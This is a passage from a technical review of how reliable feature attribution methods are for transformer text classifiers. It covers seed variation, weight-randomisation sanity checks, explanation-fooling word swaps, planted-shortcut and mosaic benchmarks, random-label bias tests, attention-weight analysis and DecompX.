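Models that make the same predictions can also have different attributions outside text classification. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores on 24 tabular datasets for models that predicted the same class. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.5. Disagreement was much more common between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models, than within one kind. A tree can represent an effect that depends on, for example, education and experience together, while a linear model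 has to approximate it with separate effects. The two models can then reach the same decision in different ways, so their SHAP scores should differ.

### A correlation of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.63

Wu and Ong concluded from their own seed test that the seed affected attribution scores only to a limited extent. The scores had Pearson correlations of 0.73 to 0.91. These numbers look much better than those of Zafar and colleagues mostly because the two studies used different measures.

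If the scores from the two classifiers follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.9 implies an expected overlap (J) of about 0.63 for the top quarter of tokens, and a correlation of 0.8 implies about 0.51. For BERT on SST-2, Zafar and colleagues found a J of 0.63 with the gradient. This is almost the same as the overlap implied by Wu and Ong's gradient correlation of 0.91 on SST-5, which also consists of film-review sentences. On IMDb, Zafar and colleagues found a J of 0.72, which is higher than Wu and Ong's correlation of 0.81 would imply.

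The conversion is only rough because attribution scores are rarely normally distributed. Suppose a text has 12 tokens, and both classifiers give "superb" a score of 10 and every other token a score between 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation will be about 0.99 even if the classifiers rank the other tokens in unrelated orders. If the two classifiers have no tokens in common in second and third place, their top quarters share only "superb", and J is 0.2.

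Pooling texts can raise a correlation too. Suppose the first classifier scores the two tokens of one text at 9 and 11 and those of another at 0.9 and 1.1, while the second classifier swaps the two scores within each text. The correlation is −1 within each text but 0.95 across all four tokens, because both classifiers give the first text much higher scores. Wu and Ong do not specify whether they correlated the scores within texts, across all tokens or after averaging by word, so it is unknown how much pooling affected their results.

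The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how much agreement to expect. Zafar and colleagues compared their overlaps with 1.0, a perfect match, which would be the right standard only if the classifiers computed the same function. Computing both measures on the same pair of classifiers would remove the remaining doubt.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

An attribution method that gives the same scores for a trained network and a random one cannot be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests for image classifiers. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations with the originals at each step. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of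 them, then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which Atanasova and colleagues also tried on text, failed, and its images hardly changed even when all the weights were random. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The rank correlation with the original explanation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random if the signs were kept, but it stayed high without them, and a bird in the photograph remained visible in the explanation.

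Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's difference from a baseline. Randomising the weights does not change the second factor in either product. A token with a long embedding therefore tends to get a large gradient × input score, positive or negative, even if the gradient is random. If tokens are ranked by absolute score, the ranking partly reflects embedding length.

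LRP can have a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps for an image network still showed a bird's structure after several blocks of weights were randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomisation test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy. Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from a randomised image transformer resembled the originals more by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

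Zafar and colleagues adapted the weight test to text. The table gives J, averaged over all 16 combinations, and infidelity for BERT on SST-2. Infidelity, the reverse of Crothers and colleagues' fidelity, is the percentage of tokens replaced before the predicted class changes, so lower is better.

| Method | J, two seeds | J, trained and random head | Infidelity, trained head | Infidelity, random head |
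|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | 50 | 42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 46 | 41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 38 | 43 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 22 | 26 |
| Random scores | about 0.14 expected | about 0.14 expected | 61 | 49 |

With the gradient, a trained classifier shared as many top tokens with a supposedly untrained classifier, which had a random head, as with another trained one. KernelSHAP distinguished the two much better, with lower overlap for the random-head classifier in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDb, where the random-head classifier seems to have predicted the same class for every text.

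The word "untrained" is misleading here, because Zafar and colleagues gave only the classification head random weights and kept the rest of the trained network. Their test therefore resembles the first step of Adebayo and colleagues' procedure. On SST-2, the four classifiers with random heads had accuracies of 21%, 22%, 30% and 80%. A classifier with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time, and reversing the labels of the first three would raise their accuracy to between 70% and 79%. The network below the head had already separated positive from negative sentences, and three of the four random heads attached the labels the wrong way round. A high overlap between unsigned scores is therefore unsurprising, since with two classes the gradient has the same length for both.

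The infidelity result is even weaker evidence against the methods. Zafar and colleagues counted the methods as failing because they beat random scores on classifiers with random heads. But such a classifier still computes its output from the tokens, so a faithful method should find the tokens that affect it, even if the predictions are useless. The result supports their practical advice to compare a method's deletion score with its score on an untrained model, because a good score alone does not show that the method has found anything the classifier learned.

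A stricter test would give every layer random weights, including the pretrained ones, as Zafar and colleagues suggested for future work. It should also keep the signs of the scores where the method provides them.

### Changing a few words

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) presents TextExplanationFooler, a program that searches for word replacements that change a classifier's explanation but not its predicted class. In one example, "excitement" was replaced with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" in a one-sentence film review. The classifier still labelled the review positive with 99% confidence, but the correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores before and after the change was below 0.2.

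The program sets each word's embedding to zero in turn and measures how much the attribution scores change. Starting with the word that causes the largest change, it tries up to 15 synonyms with the same part of speech. It keeps the one that changes the scores most without changing the predicted class, then moves on to the next word, up to 40% of the text. The search needs only the classifier's outputs and the explanations.

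Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues ran the word-replacement test on five datasets and six architectures, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In every case, the test's replacements lowered the correlation between the old and new scores more than random synonyms did. No architecture was clearly more robust than the others when the scores came from the gradient or Integrated Gradients. Attention weights in transformers changed less, although those in BERT's later layers changed more than those in its earlier ones. Replacements chosen for one model and method also changed the explanations for other models and methods, but less.

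Many of the replacements were not real synonyms. The most common in film reviews was "cinematographic" for "movie". In "press the delete key", the program replaced "press" with "newspaper". A reader would notice such edits, and it is reasonable for a classifier to process the edited sentence differently.

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore used a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and divided the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

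$$k(s)=\max_{\tilde s}\frac{d\big[A(\tilde s),A(s)\big]}{d_s(\tilde s,s)}$$

Here s is the original text, $\tilde s$ is an edited text with the same predicted class, A gives the attribution scores, d is the distance between two sets of scores, and $d_s$ is the distance between the texts. The ratio resembles a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. A high k means a small edit can greatly change the explanation. For the sentence about the delete key, the new search replaced "press" with "hit", which reduced the correlation between the scores to −0.05 and gave a k of 30. Replacing it with "newspaper" left the correlation at 0.6 and gave a k of only 1.1.

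Across most combinations of model, method and dataset, the new search raised the estimate of k by 30% to 50% when a sentence encoder measured the distance between texts, and by 50% to 150% when the distance was the drop in the text's probability under a language model. The earlier search had underestimated how fragile the explanations were. But the value of k depends heavily on the chosen distance, and two sentences that are close in a sentence encoder's representation may be far apart in the classifier's. The ratio also describes the classifier and the attribution method together, so a high k does not show which of them is fragile.

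### When unstable scores are correct

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not faithful. Their conclusion relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, under which similar inputs with similar predictions involve similar reasoning. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, objected that the model's reasoning may have changed even if its predictions did not. With two classes, even random reasoning would give two inputs the same label half the time.

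To demonstrate this, they built a classifier whose choice of evidence they could observe. One part selected about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence, and the other predicted the class from those words alone. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the predicted class but changed the selection. With up to 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selected words shared none with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With up to 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

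This experiment used no attribution method, so the instability must have come from the model. The result shows that a classifier can switch to different evidence without changing its prediction, but not that BERT does so as often. A classifier that must keep or discard each word can change its selection abruptly, whereas BERT uses all the words to varying degrees.

The three-word classifier from earlier, $f=\min(1,x_1+x_2)+0.2\,x_3$, shows that the choice of method matters too. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" each have an input value of 0.475, and a small edit raises both to 0.525, while "witty" stays at 1. The output rises from 1.15 to 1.20. The gradients change from (1, 1, 0.2) to (0, 0, 0.2), because the edit moves the sum of the first two inputs past 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients changes only from (0.475, 0.475, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The gradient is unstable but correct,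 because the slope really has changed. But it is a poor choice for someone who wants to know how much each word contributed to the output.

### Separating a fragile method from a fragile model

Rerunning the method with a larger sample, as Sarpong and Commey advise, shows how much of the instability is sampling error. A second check swaps two of BERT's attention heads, together with their output weights, which changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Any change in the attribution scores beyond rounding error would therefore come from the method. Unlike the seed test, this check compares two networks known to be equivalent.

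When the classifiers or texts really differ, researchers have to measure the classifiers' behaviour separately from the attribution scores. Suppose a method ranks "superb" first for a classifier trained with one seed and "wonderful" first for a classifier trained with another. A researcher can remove each word in turn and run both classifiers. If removing "superb" lowers the first classifier's probability by 0.4 and the second's by 0.05, and removing "wonderful" lowers them by 0.05 and 0.4, the explanations differ because the classifiers do. If both classifiers lose 0.4 without "superb" and 0.05 without "wonderful", the second explanation is a poor guide to the effect of removing single words. Researchers can make the same comparison between an original and a reworded sentence, ideally with a classifier trained on incomplete texts.

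Checking only that the predicted labels match is too weak a control for these experiments. Researchers should also compare the probabilities and the internal activations, as Atanasova and colleagues did in their test of rationale consistency. If the activations barely differ but the attribution scores differ greatly, the attribution method is the more likely cause, although a small difference in activations can matter if later layers amplify it.

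Ju and colleagues suggest making the model more stable, for example by training it on sentences altered to mislead it, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Leaving those out is not enough, since the prediction for the review with "arousal" and "wattage" kept a probability of 0.99. More robust training would make it easier to trace the remaining instability to the attribution method but, like other retraining, would not settle the question for a classifier already in use.

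## Tests in which the right answer is known

Unstable scores are hard to interpret because researchers seldom know which words a classifier relied on. To get around this, they can plant a token that decides the class, join texts whose classes they know, or train a classifier on random labels so that no word carries any information about the label. If the classifier behaves as planned, they can then compare the attribution scores with an expected answer.

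### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues (2022) motivate their experiment with an example from a film review. For one sentence, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier was judging films by the names in a review could not have used these scores to tell whether that was true.

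The researchers therefore taught classifiers a shortcut, a rule that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them at random positions in copies of ordinary texts, and labelled the copies by one of three rules:

- Single token: #0 means class 0, and #1 means class 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the class only if another special token is also present.
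- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that BERT classifiers learn, such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the 3 means little without "out of 10". Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token of a pair would predict the class by itself.

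They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, every BERT classifier trained with it was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on ordinary texts were right half the time, so the ordinary words in those texts could not explain the near-perfect accuracy.

This check is convincing for a single token but incomplete for a token in context. Every test text contained the context token, so a classifier that ignored it and always followed #0 or #1 would also have scored 100%. A faithful method would then rank #0 or #1 highly but not the context token, and would wrongly receive a lower score. Running the classifier on texts with #0 but no context token would show whether it uses the context token.

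### Precision and rank on BERT

Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks in its top k, where k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the other rules. The table gives BERT's results for a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair, in that order.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
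| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |

LIME almost always found a single planted token but often missed half of a pair. A method that always finds exactly one token of a pair has a precision of 0.5, and a developer using it would see only part of the rule and could easily misunderstand it. The second measure, mean rank, is the average number of tokens one must read down the list to see all the planted ones. It was 2, the best possible value, for the gradient norm in every two-token test, but 97 for LIME on long reviews with a token in context.

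The ranks also suggest that gradient × input usually gave the planted token an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign. On long reviews with one planted token, it ranked that token first 59% of the time, but the token's average rank was 106, so the average in the other 41% of reviews must have been about 257. That is probably close to the bottom of the list, since random scores gave an average rank of only 120 on the LSTM's version of the same reviews. LayerNorm could be the reason, because it makes the positive and negative parts of a token's score nearly cancel, which can leave the sign close to arbitrary. The gradient norm avoids this problem because it has no sign. Ranking gradient × input by absolute value might have found many more of the planted tokens, though it would not have shown which class they supported.

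Redundant evidence does not seem to explain the failures. In about half of the test texts, the ordinary words supported the same class as the planted ones, so removing a planted token might have had little effect. When Bastings and colleagues made the shortcut contradict the original label in every text, the results were very similar.

Smaller choices about how to compute the attributions also affected the results. Computing Integrated Gradients from the probability instead of the logit, still with a mask baseline, lowered its precision for a single token from 0.70 to 0.28 on the Wikipedia comments. Bastings and colleagues blame poor settings, including the mean gradient, for another group's finding that attribution methods identified only 12% to 13% of single planted tokens in SST-2.

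Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could determine a BERT classifier's label. The advice does not carry over to other networks. On an LSTM, gradient × input found every planted token, while the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair. The researchers suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. All their results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences in the table may not be reliable, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.41 for two versions of the same gradient is unlikely to be due to chance.

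### Subtler cues

Planted tokens are much simpler than most evidence in real texts because they appear nowhere else and always determine the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier tests used only extreme shortcuts. They linked one actor's name to positive reviews and another's to negative ones in about 0.3% of the training texts, then trained GPT-2 to classify reviews. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they replaced the original actor's name with the one linked to negative reviews.

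Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how well each attribution method's scores separated this actor's name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. LIME separated them better than Integrated Gradients, as in most of the BERT tests with planted tokens. A new method, which they built from the attention heads they had found processing the names, matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another. They did not test the gradient norm, so it is unclear whether its advantage holds for subtler cues. They also used GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, reads only from left to right.

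Evidence spread across a whole text may be harder still to identify. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speech model with nine seeds for each task and measured how often the same parts of a recording scored in the top 20% across seeds. Agreement was acceptable only when the task depended on particular words, as in recognising a spoken command, and the method removed whole words at a time. For identifying the speaker, where the evidence is spread across the whole recording, they found no consistently reliable combination of method and input. The study used speech and measured consistency rather than faithfulness, but it suggests that a method that finds one decisive token may not also explain a judgement about tone or style.

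Researchers can also look for reliance on cues that nobody planted, and *UNMASK* (2026) describes a first screening step. Suppose reviews that mention a certain director are usually positive. The test measures how often the classifier wrongly labels negative reviews that mention the director as positive. If the error rate is 30%, compared with 10% for negative reviews without the name (the figures are invented), the classifier may be relying on the name. The reviews could differ in other ways too, so the screening only selects candidates for a further test on altered texts. A cue that passes both steps could serve as a natural version of the planted token, although the researcher would know only that it had some influence, not that it should rank first.

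### Text mosaics

Joining texts of different classes lets researchers test an existing classifier without retraining it. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them ten at a time, and classified the result. An explanation method scored a hit if its top word for the predicted class came from a document of that class. On customer reviews, the gradient norm scored a hit 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 66% to 70% for a word picked at random. The classifiers were recurrent and convolutional networks, so this result agrees with the gradient norm's weak results on an LSTM and does not contradict its success on BERT.

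Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, applied a similar idea to DistilBERT. They built textual mosaics, each with two or four texts in random order and SEP tokens between them. Half of the texts belong to a target class and half to other classes. The attribution method explains the target class, so its positive scores should fall on the texts of that class and its negative scores on the others. TextFocus is the share of the total score that falls where it should. For text i, let $P_i$ be the sum of its positive scores divided by its number of tokens, and $Q_i$ the same for the sizes of its negative scores. If C is the set of texts in the target class, then

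$$\mathrm{TextFocus}=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}P_i+\sum_{i\notin C}Q_i}{\sum_i (P_i+Q_i)}$$

Suppose a mosaic for "positive" contains one positive sentence with P = 3 and Q = 1 and one negative sentence with P = 0.5 and Q = 1.5. The correctly placed scores, 3 and 1.5, add up to 4.5 out of a total of 6, so TextFocus is 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5.

Integrated Gradients, with the unknown-word token as baseline, averaged 0.92 on SST-2, 0.83 on IMDb and 0.94 on tweets labelled with six emotions. LIME averaged 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85 on the same datasets, respectively. The gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP all scored close to 0.5.

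The gradient's poor result does not conflict with the shortcut tests, because Mariotti and colleagues averaged each token's 768 slopes to get signed scores, and the mean gradient also did badly with planted tokens. TextFocus is poorly suited to testing the norm, which never produces a negative score. The GradientSHAP result is more surprising, because that method approximates Integrated Gradients. Mariotti and colleagues increased the number of samples until its scores added up to within 1% of the correct total, so a correct total again did not guarantee a sensible division among the tokens.

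Integrated Gradients did much better here than with planted tokens, perhaps because the mosaic is an easier test. It gives a method full credit for any positive score in the right text, even if the method highlights "the" instead of "superb", while the test with planted tokens requires the exact tokens. The two experiments also used different networks, and Bastings and colleagues did not try the unknown-word token as a baseline for Integrated Gradients on BERT.

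### Whether the classifier uses the matching text

A mosaic tests faithfulness only if the classifier's evidence for a class lies in the texts of that class. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledged that a positive review can contain criticism. If a classifier responds to "the script is weak" in a positive review, a faithful method should score those words as evidence for "negative", but TextFocus would count this as an error. To reduce the problem, they used only texts the classifier had labelled correctly. When they used misclassified texts, TextFocus scores were lower and more variable. For the same reason, Poerner and colleagues advised against taking the absolute accuracy of such tests too literally, though they thought comparisons between methods remained valid.

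Other checks support the design. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.51 on SST-2 with a randomly initialised model and 0.91 with the trained one, so its high score depends on what the classifier learned. Mariotti and colleagues also built mosaics from copies of a single sentence, and Integrated Gradients ranked the words in each copy in much the same order.

A mosaic keeps every sentence intact, which avoids the gaps that deletion tests create. But the input is still unusual for a classifier trained on single film-review sentences, because it joins four that contradict each other. Researchers could test the central assumption by removing one sentence from the mosaic at a time. If removing a positive sentence does not lower the output for "positive", there is no reason to expect that sentence to have a high score.

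### Scores on random labels

Tests with planted tokens and mosaics show whether a method finds evidence that matters. The shortcut test cannot show whether the method also highlights tokens that do not matter. A method that gave high scores to any unfamiliar token would do very well on this test, even if the classifier ignored such tokens. In December 2025, Kamp and colleagues tested for this kind of error by removing all the evidence.

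The researchers generated sequences of exactly 20 tokens and labelled them at random. One dataset mixed "the", "table" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third put distinct punctuation marks in random order. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on each dataset from ten seeds. As intended, the classifiers performed at around chance level. For each of 1,000 test sequences, they recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest.

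If nothing in the sequence predicts the class, there is no obvious reason for the top token to appear in one position more often than another. Kamp and colleagues call a systematic preference for certain positions *position bias* and a preference for certain tokens *lexical bias*. They measure both by the Jensen-Shannon distance between the observed distribution P and the uniform distribution U:

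$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+U_i}{2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For example, if a method prefers one position and treats the other 19 alike, a bias of 0.15 means that it picks the preferred position in about 15% of texts, and a bias of 0.53 means 60%, compared with 5% if it had no preference.

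The table gives position bias, with BERT first in each pair and ModernBERT second. Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP. Kamp and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input.

| Method | "The", "table", full stop | Full stop, comma | Distinct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
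| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias on BERT in all three datasets. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but more lexical bias in 15. For the distinct punctuation marks, the gradient's lexical bias was 0.34 on BERT and 0.56 on ModernBERT, so switching to the newer model does not remove the bias. Kamp and colleagues used the default settings of the Ferret software package, so their gradient may not be the L2-norm version that did so well with planted tokens.

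Deletion measures did not reveal the gradient's bias. On the distinct punctuation marks, sufficiency and comprehensiveness stayed within 0.07 of zero for every method and both models. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot detect position or lexical bias in models that have failed to learn the task. However, they measured the probability of the correct label, which was random. If removing a token lowers the probability of class 1 by 0.1, it raises the probability of class 0 by 0.1, and either class is equally likely to be the "correct" one. Unless the choice of token depends on the label, the changes cancel on average, however strongly the classifier responds to individual texts. Measuring the probability of the predicted class, as DeYoung and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

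### Chance-level classifiers

The output of a classifier that performs at chance may still depend more on the last position than on the others, for reasons unrelated to the labels, and a faithful method should then favour that position. A departure from the uniform distribution therefore does not prove an error. Differences between methods on the same classifiers are better evidence that the method contributes to the bias, but they could also arise because a gradient and LIME measure different things. Masking each position in turn and recording how much the output changes would help to distinguish a biased method from a classifier that is more sensitive to some positions than others.

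In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT to detect statements of cause and effect in texts about subjects such as climate change and traffic. Both models performed well above chance, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six orders of every set of three. Each sentence therefore appeared twice in each position, so if one sentence provides the strongest evidence, the top token should fall equally often in all three.

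The biases were much smaller than on random labels. BERT's top tokens fell slightly too often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts, which contain no causal phrase. On ModernBERT, the bias for causal texts ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. A bias of 0.11 would arise if the top token fell in one position 46% of the time and in each of the others 27%. So a clear signal seems to reduce position bias but not always eliminate it. This experiment also assumes that the classifier has no preference for late or early sentences, but when all three sentences are causal, a classifier could rely on the last one and still be right every time.

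### Outlying methods

Kamp and colleagues also tested whether a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be wrong. For each method, they averaged the distance between its distribution of top tokens and those of the other five. On random labels, the method farthest from the others had the strongest position bias for all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest lexical bias for four of the six. In the causal texts, the most distant method had the strongest sentence position bias for both models.

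The pattern is useful, but only if most of the methods are nearly right. If five methods have distributions close to uniform, a method far from those five must also be far from uniform. But if five methods were all biased toward the last sentence and a sixth was not, the unbiased method would be the outlier. An outlying method is a reasonable place to start looking for an error, but disagreement alone is not enough to reject it.

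## Comparisons with the model's internal computation

Anyone who can run a BERT classifier can also read every intermediate number it computes. Researchers use these numbers to trace a word's contribution from layer to layer, or overwrite some of them and observe whether the prediction changes. This work helps explain why attention scores are misleading and has led to better attribution methods, but descriptions of a network's internals can also be wrong.

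### Many routes from a word to the prediction

After each of BERT's first eleven layers, information from "superb" can be at any position in the text. A 20-token text therefore has $20^{11}$ (about 200 trillion) routes from the word to the final CLS vector, not counting the separate attention heads. An attribution score combines the effects of all these routes into one number, so it cannot show whether "superb" affected CLS directly or by changing the vector at "acting".

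Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each internal vector in pretrained BERT. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position fell steadily with depth, though it usually remained the largest single contribution. The contributions from other tokens came mostly from nearby words. They also trained a function to recover the original token from the vector at its position. It mostly succeeded, but sometimes failed in the later layers.

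An attention weight on "acting" in layer 10 therefore applies to a mixture of words. "Acting" probably contributes the most to that mixture, but its share may still be small. Methods that add up the attention to one position over several layers treat that position as the same word throughout, even though the mixture differs in each layer. The exact shares are uncertain because Brunner and colleagues estimated them with gradient attribution, whose own faithfulness is disputed.

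### High attention to a short vector

Attention weights also mislead within a single layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one attention head at position i as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position j, and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at j after the head has applied its value and output matrices. The contribution of j is the product of the two, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. The table gives an invented example for CLS.

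| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 |
| "superb" | 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 |
| "acting" | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |

Attention alone ranks SEP far above "superb", but "superb" adds a vector almost three times as long.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights in pretrained BERT with the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply, using 992 Wikipedia passages. For SEP, the two had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave SEP more weight tended to multiply that weight by a shorter vector. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no lower. Attention rollout ignores these lengths, which may be why it often highlights punctuation and CLS.

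Attention weights can even change without affecting a head's output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives generally exist when a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has numbers. For BERT-base, that means 66 tokens or more, so the problem affects whole reviews but not single sentences. They proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output. With this correction, the peak of attention to SEP in the middle layers disappeared, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding.

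*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a head produces its weights. A head can produce only the weights that its queries and keys allow, so whether it could produce alternative weights also depends on the size of the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar point about Jain and Wallace's artificial attention weights.

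Vector length is still an incomplete measure of importance. Two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the classification head's output.

### Carrying each token's share to the classifier

DecompX keeps track of the whole vectors. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split every internal vector into one part per input token:

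$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

Here $x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part of the vector at position i in layer ℓ that comes from input token k. DecompX passes all N parts through the network side by side. In an attention head, token k's new part at position i is the sum of its parts at all positions, weighted by the attention weights, which are held constant. LayerNorm divides every part by the standard deviation of the complete vector. Biases don't come from any token, so DecompX divides them among the tokens, giving more to tokens whose parts are long and lie along the bias.

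The activation function in the feed-forward network is harder to split, because its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for the parts. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the actual input and output, which multiplies every part by the same factor. The parts then pass through the classification head, which gives each token one signed score per class. The scores for a class add up to its logit.

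Like DecompX, earlier methods such as GlobEnc and ALTI examined the vectors within each layer, but they reduced each contribution to one number, discarding its direction, before combining the layers as rollout does. DecompX is closer to CP-LRP, the form of relevance propagation that holds attention weights fixed. If the CP-LRP rules cover the whole network, the two methods should give the same scores, apart from biases, because both turn the network into the same chain of linear steps.

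Even when word scores sum exactly to the model's output, a word's score may not predict the effect of removing it. Suppose a neuron receives +1 from "superb" and −3 from "dull". Its input is −2, which GELU, BERT's activation function, turns into about −0.05. DecompX multiplies both parts by 0.023, so "dull" gets a score of only −0.07. But "dull" is also what switches the neuron off. Without it, the input would be +1 and the output 0.84, a rise of 0.89 that the score barely reflects.

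Modarressi and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuned BERT by masking the tokens it scored highest. The table gives the average fall in the predicted probability, so a larger fall is better. QNLI, like MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and HateXplain contains online posts labelled for hate speech.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
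| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

On SST-2, keeping only the 10% of tokens with the highest DecompX scores lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points from 92.9%. Using the best gradient method to choose the tokens lowered it by 15.6 points.

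The methods compared with DecompX were weaker than they appear. Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient methods to vector lengths, which left DecompX as the only method in the table with signed scores. This favoured DecompX, since masking by unsigned scores also removes evidence against the prediction. They ran Integrated Gradients with a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps, which is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They left out LIME and SHAP, citing earlier evidence that those methods were inefficient and unreliable.

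Omitting the classification head hurt DecompX more than omitting the feed-forward networks or the biases. Without the head, DecompX had to rank tokens by vector length, so it also lost the signs of its attributions. The experiment cannot separate the effect of omitting the head from the effect of losing the signs.

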